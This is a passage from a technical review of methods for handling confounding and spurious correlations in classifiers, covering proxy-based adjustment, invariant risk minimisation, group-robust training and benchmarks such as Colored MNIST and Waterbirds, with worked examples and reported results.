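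These gains suggest that the method makes a better classifier, but they are weak evidence that it removes confounding. The experiments used the datasets' official splits, so any artefact that went with a diagnosis in training presumably did so in testing too. In the hospital example, a classifier that stops using the tag loses accuracy on such data. The improvement might come from less overfitting or from averaging many predictions. Equal weights also mean that P(c) is each entry's share of the learned dictionary, which may not match how common the artefact is among patients.

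A learned dictionary has another risk, which *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) calls improper intervention. If some entries contain part of the signal, averaging over them removes part of the effect the classifier should use. This is the same mistake as adjusting for blood pressure in the drug study.

*CouCE* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to image retrieval, where the aim is to find other pictures of the same kind of object. The confounder is the background, such as the wetland behind a bird. One module keeps a dictionary of 2,048 background patterns and penalises overlap between an image's representation and the patterns that best match it. In tests on bird species absent from the training data, the nearest match was the right species 71.1% of the time without the module, 72.3% with it, and 73.2% with the full system, which also randomises aspects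 of appearance such as lighting.

The paper derives the module from the adjustment formula, which weights each background by P(c) instead of P(c | X). But the system computes its weights by comparing the image with each dictionary entry, and the paper describes them as an approximation to P(c | X). Those weights turn the formula back into the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X), which the adjustment was supposed to replace. Xu and colleagues' module has a milder version of the same problem, because it multiplies each speaker's share by a weight that depends on the clip. Any reduction in background reliance in Yuan and colleagues' system must come from the overlap penalty, whose effect depends on whether the dictionary contains backgrounds. Measuring that reduction would require a test that changes the backgrounds and keeps the birds the same.

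## What can be done when the confounder is not measured

Balancing, reweighting and the adjustment formula all need a record of the confounder for every training case. If nobody kept one, collecting more cases of the same kind does not help. Suppose X and Y each take the values 0 and 1 equally often and agree in 90% of cases. Two different models produce exactly these data:

```
Model A (X → Y):      X = fair coin
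                      Y = X, flipped with probability 0.1

Model B (X ← U → Y):  U = fair coin
                      X = U
                      Y = U, flipped with probability 0.1
```

If someone sets X to 1, model A gives P(Y=1) = 0.9. Model B gives 0.5, because X does not appear in its equation for Y. We cannot distinguish the two models from (X, Y) pairs alone, however many we collect.

The data only narrow P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) to between 0.45 and 0.95. Half the cases already had X = 1, so setting X to 1 changes nothing for them, and 45% of all cases had both X = 1 and Y = 1. Nobody has observed the other half with X = 1, so anywhere from none to all of them might have Y = 1 if X were set to 1.

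The same problem arises for classifiers, with the arrow reversed. Let Y be a diagnosis and X a single feature of a scan. The disease may cause the feature, as with the lung sign, or the hospital, which is not recorded, may cause both, as with the tag. A classifier that uses the feature is right 90% of the time in either case, but if the hospitals' disease rates become equal, its accuracy stays at 90% in the first case and falls to 50% in the second. Telling the cases apart requires another variable or data source, and an assumption about how it relates to the confounder.

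### Measuring the mechanism

Sometimes the cause acts through an intermediate step that somebody has measured. Pearl's front-door criterion uses that step to recover the effect without the confounder. Mao and Little (2025), in *Mechanism Learning*, apply it to anti-causal tasks, with the label Y as the cause, the input X as the effect and a mechanism Z between them:

```
Y → Z → X,  together with  Y ← U → X
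```

The criterion has three conditions:

1. Every directed path from Y to X goes through Z.
2. No backdoor path from Y to Z is open.
3. Holding Y fixed blocks every backdoor path from Z to X.

The derivation chains together two effects that can be estimated separately. By the second condition, the effect of Y on Z is unconfounded, so P(z | do(y)) = P(z | y). The effect of Z on X is confounded through Z ← Y ← U → X, but Y blocks that path, so the adjustment formula applies with Y as the adjustment variable. Together they give

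```
P(x | do(y)) = Σ_z P(z | y) Σ_y′ P(x | y′, z) · P(y′)
```

The right-hand side does not contain U. Training data for a label y come from weighting each recorded case n by P(z_n | y) / P(z_n | y_n), where z_n and y_n are that case's mechanism and label.

Suppose nobody recorded the hospital in the example with laboratory labels, but doctors did measure whether each patient had fluid in the lungs. Fluid is present in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and it appears on the scan as the lung sign. To build the pneumonia class, the method gives every sick patient a weight of 1, healthy patients with fluid a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and healthy patients without it a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. It therefore uses scans of healthy people as examples of pneumonia. These scans show what fluid looks like in patients who mostly went to the other hospital. If 500 of 1,000 patients are sick,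 the sick and healthy groups each have a total weight of 500. Hospital 1's tag is on 90% of the sick patients' scans and 10% of the healthy patients' scans, so it appears on half of the weighted class, while the lung sign appears on 80% of it. In the healthy class, built the same way, the tag also appears on half of the scans but the lung sign on only 20%, so a classifier trained on both classes learns the lung sign.

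Little and Badawy's causal bootstrapping can draw cases with these weights, but it repeats a few heavily weighted cases many times. Mao and Little instead fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the weighted cases of each class and sample new inputs from it. They tested this on handwritten 2s and 6s where the 6s tended to have brighter backgrounds. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained in the ordinary way was 97% accurate on images with the same tendency and 76% accurate when brightness was unrelated to the digit. Trained on the sampled images, it was 95% and 94% accurate. Bootstrapping did nearly as well, with 95% and 93%.

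Mao and Little's evidence from real data is weaker. The task was to detect types of bleeding in brain scans, with the region that radiologists had outlined as the mechanism. On held-out scans, ordinary training had a better F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) than mechanism learning, 0.94 against 0.92. On a "non-confounded" test set, mechanism learning scored 0.98 and ordinary training 0.84, but Mao and Little had no real non-confounded scans and sampled this test set from their own fitted mixtures. This favours mechanism learning, because its network trained on samples from the same mixtures.

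The brain scans also fit the graph poorly. Radiologists drew the outlines by looking at the images, so anything that alters the images, such as the scanner, may also alter the outlines. Slices without bleeding presumably have empty outlines, so no slices correspond to the healthy patients with fluid. Slices without bleeding then get a weight of zero in the bleeding classes, and slices with bleeding get a weight of zero in the normal class. The weighting therefore leaves any confounding between bleeding and normal slices in place.

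Even with a suitable mechanism, the method discards any signal that doesn't pass through it. If pneumonia left a second trace on the scan, unrelated to fluid, that trace would appear equally often in both weighted classes, as the tag does.

### Correcting for a noisy stand-in

A proxy is a measured variable that depends on the confounder, such as a patient's neighbourhood when the confounder is income and nobody recorded it. Adjusting for the proxy as if it were the confounder usually removes only part of the bias, because the proxy puts some people in the wrong group. Kuroki and Pearl showed in 2014 how to correct these errors in some graphs with discrete variables, and Miao and colleagues developed a method in 2018 that avoids reconstructing the confounder.

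Later work adapts these results to classifiers used in a new place where the confounder is more or less common. It assumes latent shift, meaning that the distribution of U changes but the distribution of the other variables given U does not. The aim is to find the best predictor for the new place, so the classifier may still use a marker as long as its predictions are updated.

Take the earlier gene example, with a 50% risk of disease for carriers and 5% for others, and an abnormality on the scans of 90% of carriers and 10% of others. The risk for someone with the abnormality fell from 36% to 12% when the share of carriers fell from 20% to 2%. Suppose nobody has sequenced the gene, but doctors recorded family history W, which is positive for 80% of carriers and 20% of others. In the training population, 36.2% of people with the abnormality are sick and 61.5% have a family history. Among people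 without it, the figures are 6.2% and 21.6%. We look for two numbers, h(1) for people with a family history and h(0) for people without one, whose average equals the disease rate in both groups:

```
0.615 · h(1) + 0.385 · h(0) = 0.362
0.216 · h(1) + 0.784 · h(0) = 0.062
```

The solution is h(1) = 0.65 and h(0) = −0.10. These values exaggerate the difference between the two groups to correct for errors in the proxy, and are not probabilities. Among carriers h averages 0.8 · 0.65 − 0.2 · 0.10 = 0.50, and among others it averages 0.05. These are the true disease rates, although the calculation never used the gene. In the new population, 29.3% of people with the abnormality have a family history, so their predicted risk is 0.293 · 0.65 − 0.707 · 0.10 = 0.12. This prediction required no diagnoses from the new population.

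*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) calls h a bridge function and estimates it for images and other continuous data. In the example, if family history were equally common among carriers and others, the two equations would have the same left-hand side and no unique solution. In general, the method requires completeness, which means roughly that the observed variables respond to every difference in the confounder. It also requires positivity, because the carriers' risk cannot be estimated from training data that contains no carriers.

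The example also assumed that the abnormality has no direct effect on the disease. When the input does affect the label directly, groups with different inputs differ in that effect as well as in the confounder, so the equations no longer isolate the confounder. Tsai and colleagues offer two solutions. The first records a concept, an intermediate variable that carries the input's whole direct effect on the label, and solves the equations separately for each value of the concept. The second uses several source populations with different distributions of the confounder and solves the equations separately for each input. With discrete variables, the second method needs at least as many source populations, and at least as many proxy values, as the confounder has values.

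Their counterexample shows that no finite number of populations is guaranteed to be enough for a continuous confounder. In it, the confounder is an angle u, with density proportional to 1 + cos(ru) in population r. A bridge function whose error at angle u is cos((k+1)u) has an average error of exactly zero in populations 1 to k, so it fits all of them perfectly but fails in population k + 1.

Tsai and colleagues tried both methods on chest X-rays that they had resampled so that patients' sex predicted whether the X-ray was normal. They used patients' age as the proxy. The method that uses a concept, in this case the radiology report, recovered much of the performance of a model trained on the new population. The method that uses several source populations instead, in this case two, did no better than similar models that ignored the new population. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the sources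 may have been too few or too alike.

#### Recovering the proxy's error rates

A bridge function needs the proxy in the new population as well as in training. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, need only unlabelled inputs there, because they first work out how the proxy depends on the confounder. In the simplest case X, W and U have equally many values. Fix one value c of the concept and one label y, and make two tables from the training data, one of P(x, w | c) and one of P(y, x, w | c). Since the proxy depends only on U, and the label only on U and the concept, the tables factor into matrices:

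```
A = L · D · R          L holds P(x | u, c),  D holds P(u | c) on its diagonal
B = L · D · Λ · R      R holds P(w | u),  Λ holds P(y | c, u) on its diagonal

A⁻¹B = R⁻¹ · Λ · R
```

L and D cancel. The last line is an eigendecomposition, a standard calculation that recovers R, and with it the error rates of a proxy for something nobody observed. It works only if the inverses exist and P(y | c, u) is different for each value of u. The values of U come out in arbitrary order, which doesn't matter because the final formula sums over them. Writing p for the training population and q for the new one,

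```
q(y | x)  ∝  Σ_u p(y | x, u) · p(u | x) · q(u)/p(u)
q(x)/p(x)  =  Σ_u p(u | x) · q(u)/p(u)
```

The second line gives the ratios q(u)/p(u) from unlabelled inputs, and the first uses them to update the predictions.

In a simulation where the confounder's frequency rose from 10% in the source population to 90% in the new one, a classifier trained on the source had an AUROC of 0.96 on the source and 0.69 on the new population. A neural-network version of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' method reached 0.81 on the new population. Applying the formula with the true confounder gave 0.92, as did training on labelled data from the new population. The eigendecomposition was fragile, and did worse than the classifier with no adaptation when the proxy was very noisy.

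The independence assumptions behind the factorisation generally cannot be tested, since they concern an unobserved variable. The correction is unnecessary when the input reveals the confounder exactly, as the hospital tag does. P(Y | X) then stays the same when only the mix of hospitals changes. If a hospital's rate of pneumonia changes, the latent shift assumption fails, and neither a proxy for the hospital nor a bridge function corrects the classifier.

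#### Fewer proxies, or coarser ones

Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, manage with a single proxy and no concept. They assume that for each value of the confounder some input makes that value probable, with probability at least η > 1/2. The error in the recovered P(U | X) is then at most a constant times

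```
(1 − η) / (2η − 1)
```

The ratio is 0.06 at η = 0.95 and 2 at η = 0.6. They argue that η approaches 1 as inputs gain more informative features. This makes the confounder easier to recover but the correction less necessary, because an input with enough features is sufficient to infer the confounder.

One procedure trains a separate output layer for each value of the confounder, on top of a shared network, and reweights the layers using unlabelled inputs from the new population. In a test on US census data, the confounder divided people into two groups, which made up 95% and 5% of the training population and 5% and 95% of the new one. The procedure predicted whether people had long commutes with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for ordinary training. The test used a synthetic proxy for the confounder.

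A proxy may also be too coarse to distinguish some values of the confounder. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, imagine an expert who rates drone manufacturers and gives several of them the same rating. They group the manufacturers that the rating cannot distinguish and prove that the best predictor is still identifiable if the source populations mix the groups in sufficiently different proportions. The theorem also requires that manufacturers in the same group not differ in ways that matter for the outcome, which nobody can check directly. If two manufacturers with the same rating build drones of different speeds, replacing one with the other changes the outcome but not the ratings.

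Rahiminasab and colleagues' experiments show how much coarse proxies can harm predictions. On both fully synthetic datasets, and at all five sizes of shift, Tsai and colleagues' method had a larger error than a baseline trained on a few labelled cases from the new population. At the largest shift in one of these datasets, the error was 1.09 for Tsai and colleagues' method and 0.73 for the baseline. Rahiminasab and colleagues' own method, which also uses a few such labels and chooses which proxies to collect, had an error of 0.40.

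### Comparing environments

Data from several hospitals can reveal a marker without any proxy if the marker's association with the label differs between hospitals. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed in 2016, uses differences between environments, such as hospitals, to look for the label's causes. If the environments change the features but do not act on the label directly, regressing the label on all its direct causes gives residuals with the same distribution in every environment. The method tests each subset of features for this property and keeps the features that belong to every subset that passes. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so the search is impractical for images. An unmeasured confounder can also make the test fail even for the true causes, because its influence on the label ends up in the residuals.

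Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the search with a training objective. It splits the predictor into a representation φ of the input and a final classifier f. With R_e for the average error in environment e, the objective is

```
minimise    Σ_e R_e(f ∘ φ)
subject to  f being the best classifier on top of φ in every environment e
```

A representation that contains the tag should violate the constraint, because the best use of the tag differs between environments. The constraint is difficult to enforce exactly, so in practice f is just multiplication by 1, and training adds a penalty for any environment where a different multiplier w would do better:

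```
Σ_e [ R_e(φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]
```

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated the idea on Colored MNIST, a set of digits with a planted colour confounder.

#### A linear case where IRM keeps the marker

IRM can fail even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Take the linear model from earlier, with S = Y + noise, M = U + noise and a confounder of strength γ, and let the noise variances be 0.5 for S and 0.25 for M. Two training environments have γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9. The signal alone satisfies the constraint, because its best weight is 2/3 in both. Now consider the single representation φ = aS + bM. The best multiplier for φ is 1 when the covariance of φ with Y equals the variance of φ:

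```
a + bγ = 1.5a² + 1.25b² + 2abγ
```

When a = 1/2, the γ terms cancel and the equation gives b = 0.316. So φ = 0.5S + 0.316M satisfies the constraint for every γ, and adding environments of this kind would not rule it out. Its average squared error is 0.5 − 0.316γ, which is lower than the signal's error in both training environments, so IRM selects it.

| Predictor | γ = 0.8 (training) | γ = 0.9 (training) | γ = −0.8 (new) |
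|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on pooled data | 0.249 | 0.209 | 0.889 |
| IRM | 0.247 | 0.215 | 0.753 |
| S alone | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

IRM loses almost no training accuracy but offers little protection. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analysed a linear classification model in 2020 and found that, under mild conditions, IRM discards the markers if there are more environments than marker dimensions. With fewer environments, a predictor that uses the markers can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower training error than the invariant predictor. An image can contain many markers, and few datasets come from as many hospitals.

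#### Penalising unequal errors

Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) replaces the constraint with a penalty on how much the error differs between environments:

```
Σ_e R_e + β · Variance(R_1, R_2, …)
```

In the example above, the error of aS + bM changes with γ at a rate of 2b(a − 1), so a strong penalty forces either b = 0 or a = 1. The best predictor with b = 0 has an error of 0.333, and any predictor with a = 1 has an error of at least 0.5, so VREx selects a predictor that uses only the signal. But VREx relies on the right predictor being equally accurate everywhere. If one hospital's laboratory makes more labeling mistakes, the right predictor has a larger error there, and the penalty pushes training away from it.

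Each method also misses certain differences between environments. In *From Training to Deployment*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) analysed a linear model in which each environment shifts the average of the spurious features. With shifts of −1, 1 and 1, the test behind invariant causal prediction detects the spurious features, but the IRM penalty is zero because it depends on the squares of the shifts, which are all 1. Their own diagnostic, which tests an already trained model, also detects this pattern. When the third environment is the reference, however, it misses shifts of 1, −1 and 0, which IRM detects.

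#### Using unlabelled data from the new setting

Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, assume one labelled source, unlabelled inputs from the new setting and a hidden confounder whose variance differs between the two. In their linear model the confounder changes the best predictor, so reweighting the training inputs to resemble the new ones does not solve the problem. They look for a lower-dimensional projection of the input that predicts the label well and has similar variances and covariances in both settings. They prove that, with strong enough penalties, nearly all solutions that training can settle on lie close to the directions that the confounder does not affect. The method loses any real signal in the directions that the confounder does affect.

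The penalty cannot detect a confounder whose link to the label reverses while its variance stays the same. With the values from the earlier error table (γ = 0.8, σ² = 1, τ² = 0.25), only the covariance between S and M changes, so the penalty does not rule out either feature on its own. A search for a single direction would select the marker because its training error is lower, 0.488 against 0.50 for the signal. After the reversal, the marker's error would be 2.54.

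#### When no invariant relationship exists

IRM and VREx look for one predictor that suits every environment. If the environments differ in how common a hidden confounder is, there may be no such predictor. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example like Simpson's paradox, where Y increases with X within each environment but decreases with X in the pooled data. Ordinary regression learned the wrong direction, and IRM, VREx and group-robust training behaved similarly. Prashant and colleagues ran a simulation in which the confounder changed how the label depended on the input. IRM was 47% accurate and VREx 52%, compared with 48% for ordinary training and 90% for Prashant and colleagues' proxy method. IRM and VREx were given the confounder's true value for every training case, but the proxy method was not.

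In that situation the predictor has to vary with the environment. Reddy and colleagues gave a linear regression model summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, and the model then learned the right direction. In their example, the average of the hidden confounder differs between environments and shifts the average of X, so the summaries serve as a proxy for the confounder. Adding a separate measured variable that carried information about the confounder further improved predictions in new environments.

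## Experiments with planted confounders

In several of the tests described so far, researchers created the confounding themselves, for instance by giving handwritten 6s brighter backgrounds than 2s. In such an experiment, they know which feature is the marker, choose how often it agrees with the label in training, and can change that rate in the test data without changing anything else. The resulting loss of accuracy shows how much a classifier relied on the marker. Two such datasets, Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, became standard benchmarks.

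### Coloured digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built Colored MNIST from MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits:

1. Give each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip the label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label.
3. Colour the image red or green to match the final label, but use the wrong colour with probability p.

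The two training environments have p = 0.2 and p = 0.1, and the test environment has p = 0.9. Colour therefore predicts the label with 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test, while the digit's shape predicts it with 75% accuracy in all three environments. Colour is the better predictor in training because of the label noise in step 2, just as the tag was the better predictor in the hospital example because the lung sign was unreliable.

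| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

No rule based on colour and shape can beat 85% on new images from the training environments, so the network that scored 87.4% in training must also have memorised some of the label noise. Compared with that network, IRM's accuracy was 17 points lower in training but 50 points higher in the test, where it came close to the accuracy of a network trained without colour.

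Strictly speaking, Colored MNIST has no confounder. The arrows run from digit to label and from label to colour, so setting the label from outside also changes the colour. A classifier that predicts from colour passes the test that the tag classifier failed, because P(Ŷ=1 | do(Y=1)) equals P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1). Relying on colour is a mistake here only because the colouring rule changes between environments. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) calls the original dataset anti-causal because the label affects the colour, and adds a version in which the association between colour and label comes from confounding.

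In a separate set of regression problems, Arjovsky and colleagues planted a hidden confounder in four of eight set-ups. It affected the outcome, its causes and its effects. IRM recovered the true weights more accurately than ordinary regression and invariant causal prediction in all eight set-ups. The linear example in the previous section, where IRM kept the marker, shows that this success depends on how the environments differ.

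Later tests on coloured digits were less favourable to IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the roles in some versions of the task, so that colour, not shape, had the stable link to the label. IRM's failures were more visible in those versions than in the original. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used two colours per label and tried two ways of dividing the images into environments. IRM never did better than ordinary training, although a network trained on grey images worked perfectly. IRM's result is to be expected if the two labels had no colours in common, as the description suggests. Colour would then identify the label in every environment, so the best use of it would be the same everywhere and IRM's constraint would not exclude it.

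### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto other scenes. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in a forest. The 4,795 training images consist of 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test images, each kind of bird is split evenly between land and water. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

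A network pretrained on a large general collection of photographs and then trained in the ordinary way classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy, weighted to match the training mix, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

Group-robust training minimises the highest average error of any group instead of the overall average. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm repeats three steps:

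1. Measure the network's error on examples from one group.
2. Increase that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the error, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the error, with a step size proportional to the group's weight.

If the network fits every training image, no group has any error left, and the new objective has almost nothing to correct. This is the same difficulty that makes fixed weights lose their effect in large networks. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the network from fitting everything, either by penalising large weights much more than usual or by ending training early. Worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds test images was:

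| Setting | Ordinary training | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Restraining the network with a strong penalty made ordinary training worse. A network that cannot memorise the exceptions misclassifies them, because they contribute little to the average error. On celebrity photographs, where the label was blond hair and the marker was gender, ordinary and group-robust training both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy at standard settings. With the strong penalty, group-robust training reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%.

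Small groups also generalise worse than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues tried adding C/√n to the error of a group with n examples, where C is a tuned constant. This raised the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with fixed weights inversely proportional to group size, and 91.4% with group-robust training. But on a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, fixed weights did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group-robust training reached 77.7%.

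Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether confounded networks fail to learn the signal or learn it and then give it too little weight. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on images of the birds against plain grey. A network trained on the usual version, where the background matches the bird in 95% of images, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When the background matched the bird in every training image, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The confounded networks could therefore recognise birds nearly as well as a network trained only on birds against grey, which reached 95.5%.

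This suggested a quick correction. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the network normally, discarded its last layer, and fitted a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. The last layer is a linear classifier on the features that the rest of the network computes, so fitting it takes minutes. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, compared with 91.4% for group-robust training. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The initial 74.9% is 15 points above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for standard settings on the same dataset, so differences of a few points between papers mean little.

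Prior training on general photographs might explain why the networks already had good features for birds. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half was an easy marker, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was the signal: a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the marker matched the label in every training image, the networks got no images right in the worst group. A new last layer still separated 7s from 9s and coats from dresses with high accuracy, but not cars from trucks. When the marker matched the label in 99% of training images, a new last layer separated all three pairs almost as well as a network trained on the signal alone. So the features usually contain the signal unless the marker is both perfectly matched to the label and far simpler than the signal.

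### Small datasets and stronger links

With group labels and a balanced set of images for tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 60% to above 90% within three years. Researchers have since tested correction methods without those advantages. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods on datasets of 1,000 images, in which the marker matched the label 98% of the time in at least one class. Each rare group had eight training images and only two validation images, which were used to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

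They planted or strengthened the confounder in four tasks:

- judging the brightness of a small square, where the marker was the brightness of the background
- recognising smiles, where the marker was the opacity of a watermark
- recognising blond hair, where the marker was gender
- finding cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, where the marker was the colour cast of each hospital's images

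The first four tasks each had two versions, one with two rare groups and one with a single rare group. The fifth task, judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, had a natural confounder, the follicle's size. There were nine settings in all.

Besides group-robust training and last-layer retraining, the experiments included two methods that look for a direction in the network's internal representation corresponding to the confounder. P-ClArC removes that direction from every representation, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on sensitivity to it. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters each image with a generative model until the classifier changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the image's true class has not changed, the classifier must have responded to something irrelevant, and the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original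 label.

Averaging the published results over the nine settings gives the following. Average group accuracy is the mean of the accuracies in the four groups.

| Method | Needs confounder labels | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | no | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | yes, for a balanced subset | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group-robust training | yes, for every image | 71.3% | 48.4% |
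| P-ClArC | yes, for a representative subset | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | yes, for a representative subset | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | no, but needs a teacher | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The two older methods helped much less here than on Waterbirds, partly because of the experiment's design. Kirichenko and colleagues recommended fitting the new last layer on held-out images. Delzer and Bender had none to spare, so they reused 32 training images. In most cases the network already classified these perfectly, which left little error to learn from. On the follicles, the balanced set had 372 images and the network had not fitted them all, and retraining the last layer raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%. The other method, group-robust training, started from an already confounded network instead of from scratch.

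The winning method also had a teacher that the others lacked. This was a network trained on a version of the data with equal groups, standing in for a human expert. Anyone who has such a dataset could train on it directly, so the results show what the method could do with a reliable expert rather than what it does without confounder labels. Bender is also one of the method's inventors. But on the tissue images with one rare group, the method left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while last-layer retraining reached 81.8% and 60.5%.

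Four of the five methods need the confounder's value for at least some images, and in practice it may not be recorded. Delzer and Bender tried to recover the values by computing a heat map of important pixels for each image and grouping similar maps. For the brightness task, the groups matched the true values almost perfectly. For the smiles, only 20% of the images assigned to one rare group belonged there, and in four of the nine settings the groups were too poor to use. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand, knowing what they were looking for.

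When a rare group has two validation images, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it a poor guide for choosing settings. On the brightness task with two rare groups, RR-ClArC scored 79.6% with the true confounder values and 86.8% with recovered values that were nearly identical to them. A gap of seven points between methods on a single dataset may therefore be noise.

### Penalties on review text

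Researchers can also use a planted link to test whether the right correction depends on the causal direction. Veitch and colleagues trained the language model BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, with a penalty on the difference between its predictions for the two values of an attribute Z. The marginal penalty compares all reviews with Z = 0 to all those with Z = 1, and suits causal tasks with confounding. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately for each label, and suits anti-causal tasks.

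In the synthetic experiment, the label was the review's score, so the task was anti-causal. The attribute altered the words "the" and "a", for example by turning "the" into "thexxxxx". Label and attribute agreed in 30% of the training reviews, so a classifier could be right 70% of the time by predicting the opposite of the attribute. Veitch and colleagues then changed these words in each test review to match the opposite attribute and counted how often the predicted label flipped. The conditional penalty reduced flips to 1.4% with little effect on accuracy. The best run with the marginal penalty had a flip rate of 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties lowered accuracy, just as requiring equal proportions of positive predictions at both hospitals would harm the classifier that follows the lung sign.

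In the experiments on natural reviews, the attribute was sentiment, measured by the star rating, and the test edits swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. One task was to predict whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", which is anti-causal because the product shapes the text. The other was to predict whether readers had found the review helpful, which is causal. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the edits. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the edits than it was with no penalty.

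Veitch and colleagues also varied the link between label and sentiment in the test data. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as agreement between the two rose from 30%, and in the causal task it was below chance at 80%. Accuracy fell much less for models with the matching penalty, though they were slightly less accurate on data like the training set. The reviews were natural, but the researchers planted the link. For the causal task, they counted a review as helpful if its votes exceeded a threshold that differed for positive and negative reviews, so the association came from the labelling rule and not from a separate common cause.

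A penalty of the right type can still leave the marker in use. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, give an example with environments in place of the attribute. A stable feature s determines the label, which is positive when s is above zero, and each environment adds a constant e. The classifier sees

```
x₁ = s + e
x₂ = e
```

In one training environment, e = 1 and s lies between 1 and 3 for positive cases and between −2 and 0 for negative ones. In the other, e = 2 and the ranges are 0 to 2 and −3 to −1. In both environments, x₁ lies between 2 and 4 for positive cases and between −1 and 1 for negative ones. x₁ therefore passes the conditional test exactly, and a threshold of 1.5 classifies every training case correctly. In a new environment with e = 0 and s between −2 and 2, x₁ exceeds the threshold in only a quarter of the positive cases, and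 accuracy is 62.5%. The correct rule, x₁ − x₂ > 0, fails the conditional test because the distribution of s given the label differs between the training environments.

They also planted a simple marker beside a more complex feature, the "slab", whose link to the label was the same in every environment. The marker matched the label perfectly in one training environment and with 10% noise in the other, but was pure noise in the test. Ordinary training scored 57.6% in the test. Six methods that align the distributions of the network's representations across environments, with or without conditioning on the label, scored between 53.0% and 64.7%. Training the network to represent cases from different environments similarly if they had the same slab value gave 77.8%. This method requires knowing which cases match, which is rarely possible with natural data.

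### Edited training pairs

Researchers who work with text can create matching cases by editing. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to change each document as little as possible so that a different label became correct, then trained on both versions. The text the workers left unchanged appears once with each label, so it stops predicting the label. The workers only need to know what the label means, so nobody has to identify the confounder.

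One of their tasks was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The edited test set contains pairs in which workers changed one sentence.

| Training data | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2% | 49.6% |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 pairs, original and edited | 73.5% | 67.1% |
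| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Classifiers trained on a mix of original and edited pairs did better on edited pairs than classifiers trained on sixty times as many original pairs. On original pairs, they did worse than classifiers trained on the same number of unedited pairs, because the edits removed associations that still held in the original data.

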